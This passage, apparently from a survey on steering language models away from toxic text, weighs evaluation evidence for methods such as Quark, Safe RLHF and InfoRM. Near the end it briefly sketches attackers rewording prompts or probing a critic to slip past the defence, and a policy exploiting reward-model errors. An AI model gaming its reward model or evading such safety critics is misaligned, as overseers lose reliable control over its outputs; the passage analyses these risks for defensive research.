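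The GPT-4o check is stronger evidence for Hu and colleagues' sparse steering than the scores from a reward model related to the critic's, because GPT-4o played no part in training the critic. Still, agreement between language models doesn't show that people would agree. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's preferences matched human ones well, but that work can't guarantee agreement on subtle toxicity. They also showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the first.

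Human ratings have a weakness of their own, which is sample size. To detect a fall from 4% to 2% toxic texts with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

texts per model. Snell and colleagues collected about 160 ratings per model, which was enough to separate the unfiltered model from ILQL but not to separate two good methods. The crowdworkers' judgements in Safe RLHF are the most convincing in the table because the fall in harmful answers was so large. Even there, the raters applied guidelines similar to those behind the training labels, so people with a different view of harm might judge the answers differently.

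### Longer texts, other languages and larger models

There is fairly good evidence that steering carries over to new prompts. Quark still worked on creative writing prompts, and Miao and colleagues tested their method on two collections they had not used for training. One of these, PKU-SafeRLHF, includes adversarial prompts. On it, InfoRM with IBL beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on all four language models. The narrowest margin was 35.5% against 20.6%, and the widest was 47.3% against 12.6%.

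The older toxicity results are weak evidence about long answers, because the texts were so short. For 3.5% of prompts, Quark produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts of 20 tokens each. If every stretch of 20 tokens carried the same independent risk, 3.5% of 500-token answers would also contain something toxic. The real figure could be higher or lower, since an insult makes further insults more likely and a polite opening makes them less likely. The newer studies of 7-billion-parameter models score full answers, but mostly for harm in general rather than toxicity specifically.

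The lack of testing over whole conversations is a larger gap. The studies in the table score one continuation or reply at a time, even where the model sees earlier messages, so they don't measure whether a persistent user can gradually lead a steered model into writing abusive text. A critic trained on single replies may also give poor estimates late in a conversation, when the text no longer resembles its training data.

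The tests were also in English. Perspective scores Hindi and German text unevenly, which is a reason to expect methods that use it to give different results in other languages. A critic that reads the model's internal state might transfer better if the model represents the same idea similarly in several languages, but the filter's tests used three English datasets, so they don't show whether it would.

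Several groups have tested hostile prompts, and Dai and colleagues also collected new ones between rounds of training. A fixed collection, such as the one Hu and colleagues used, is a weaker test than an attacker who can see which requests fail and reword them. An attacker who also had access to the critic could search for openings that it wrongly rates as safe and use them to get past the defence.

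The largest steered model in the table has 14 billion parameters, about 18 times as many as GPT-2 Large but far fewer than GPT-3. The comparison by Gao and colleagues is some evidence that larger policies don't over-optimize sooner, but it covers only two policy sizes, the larger with 6 billion parameters. A more capable policy might also find errors in the reward model that a small one couldn't exploit.
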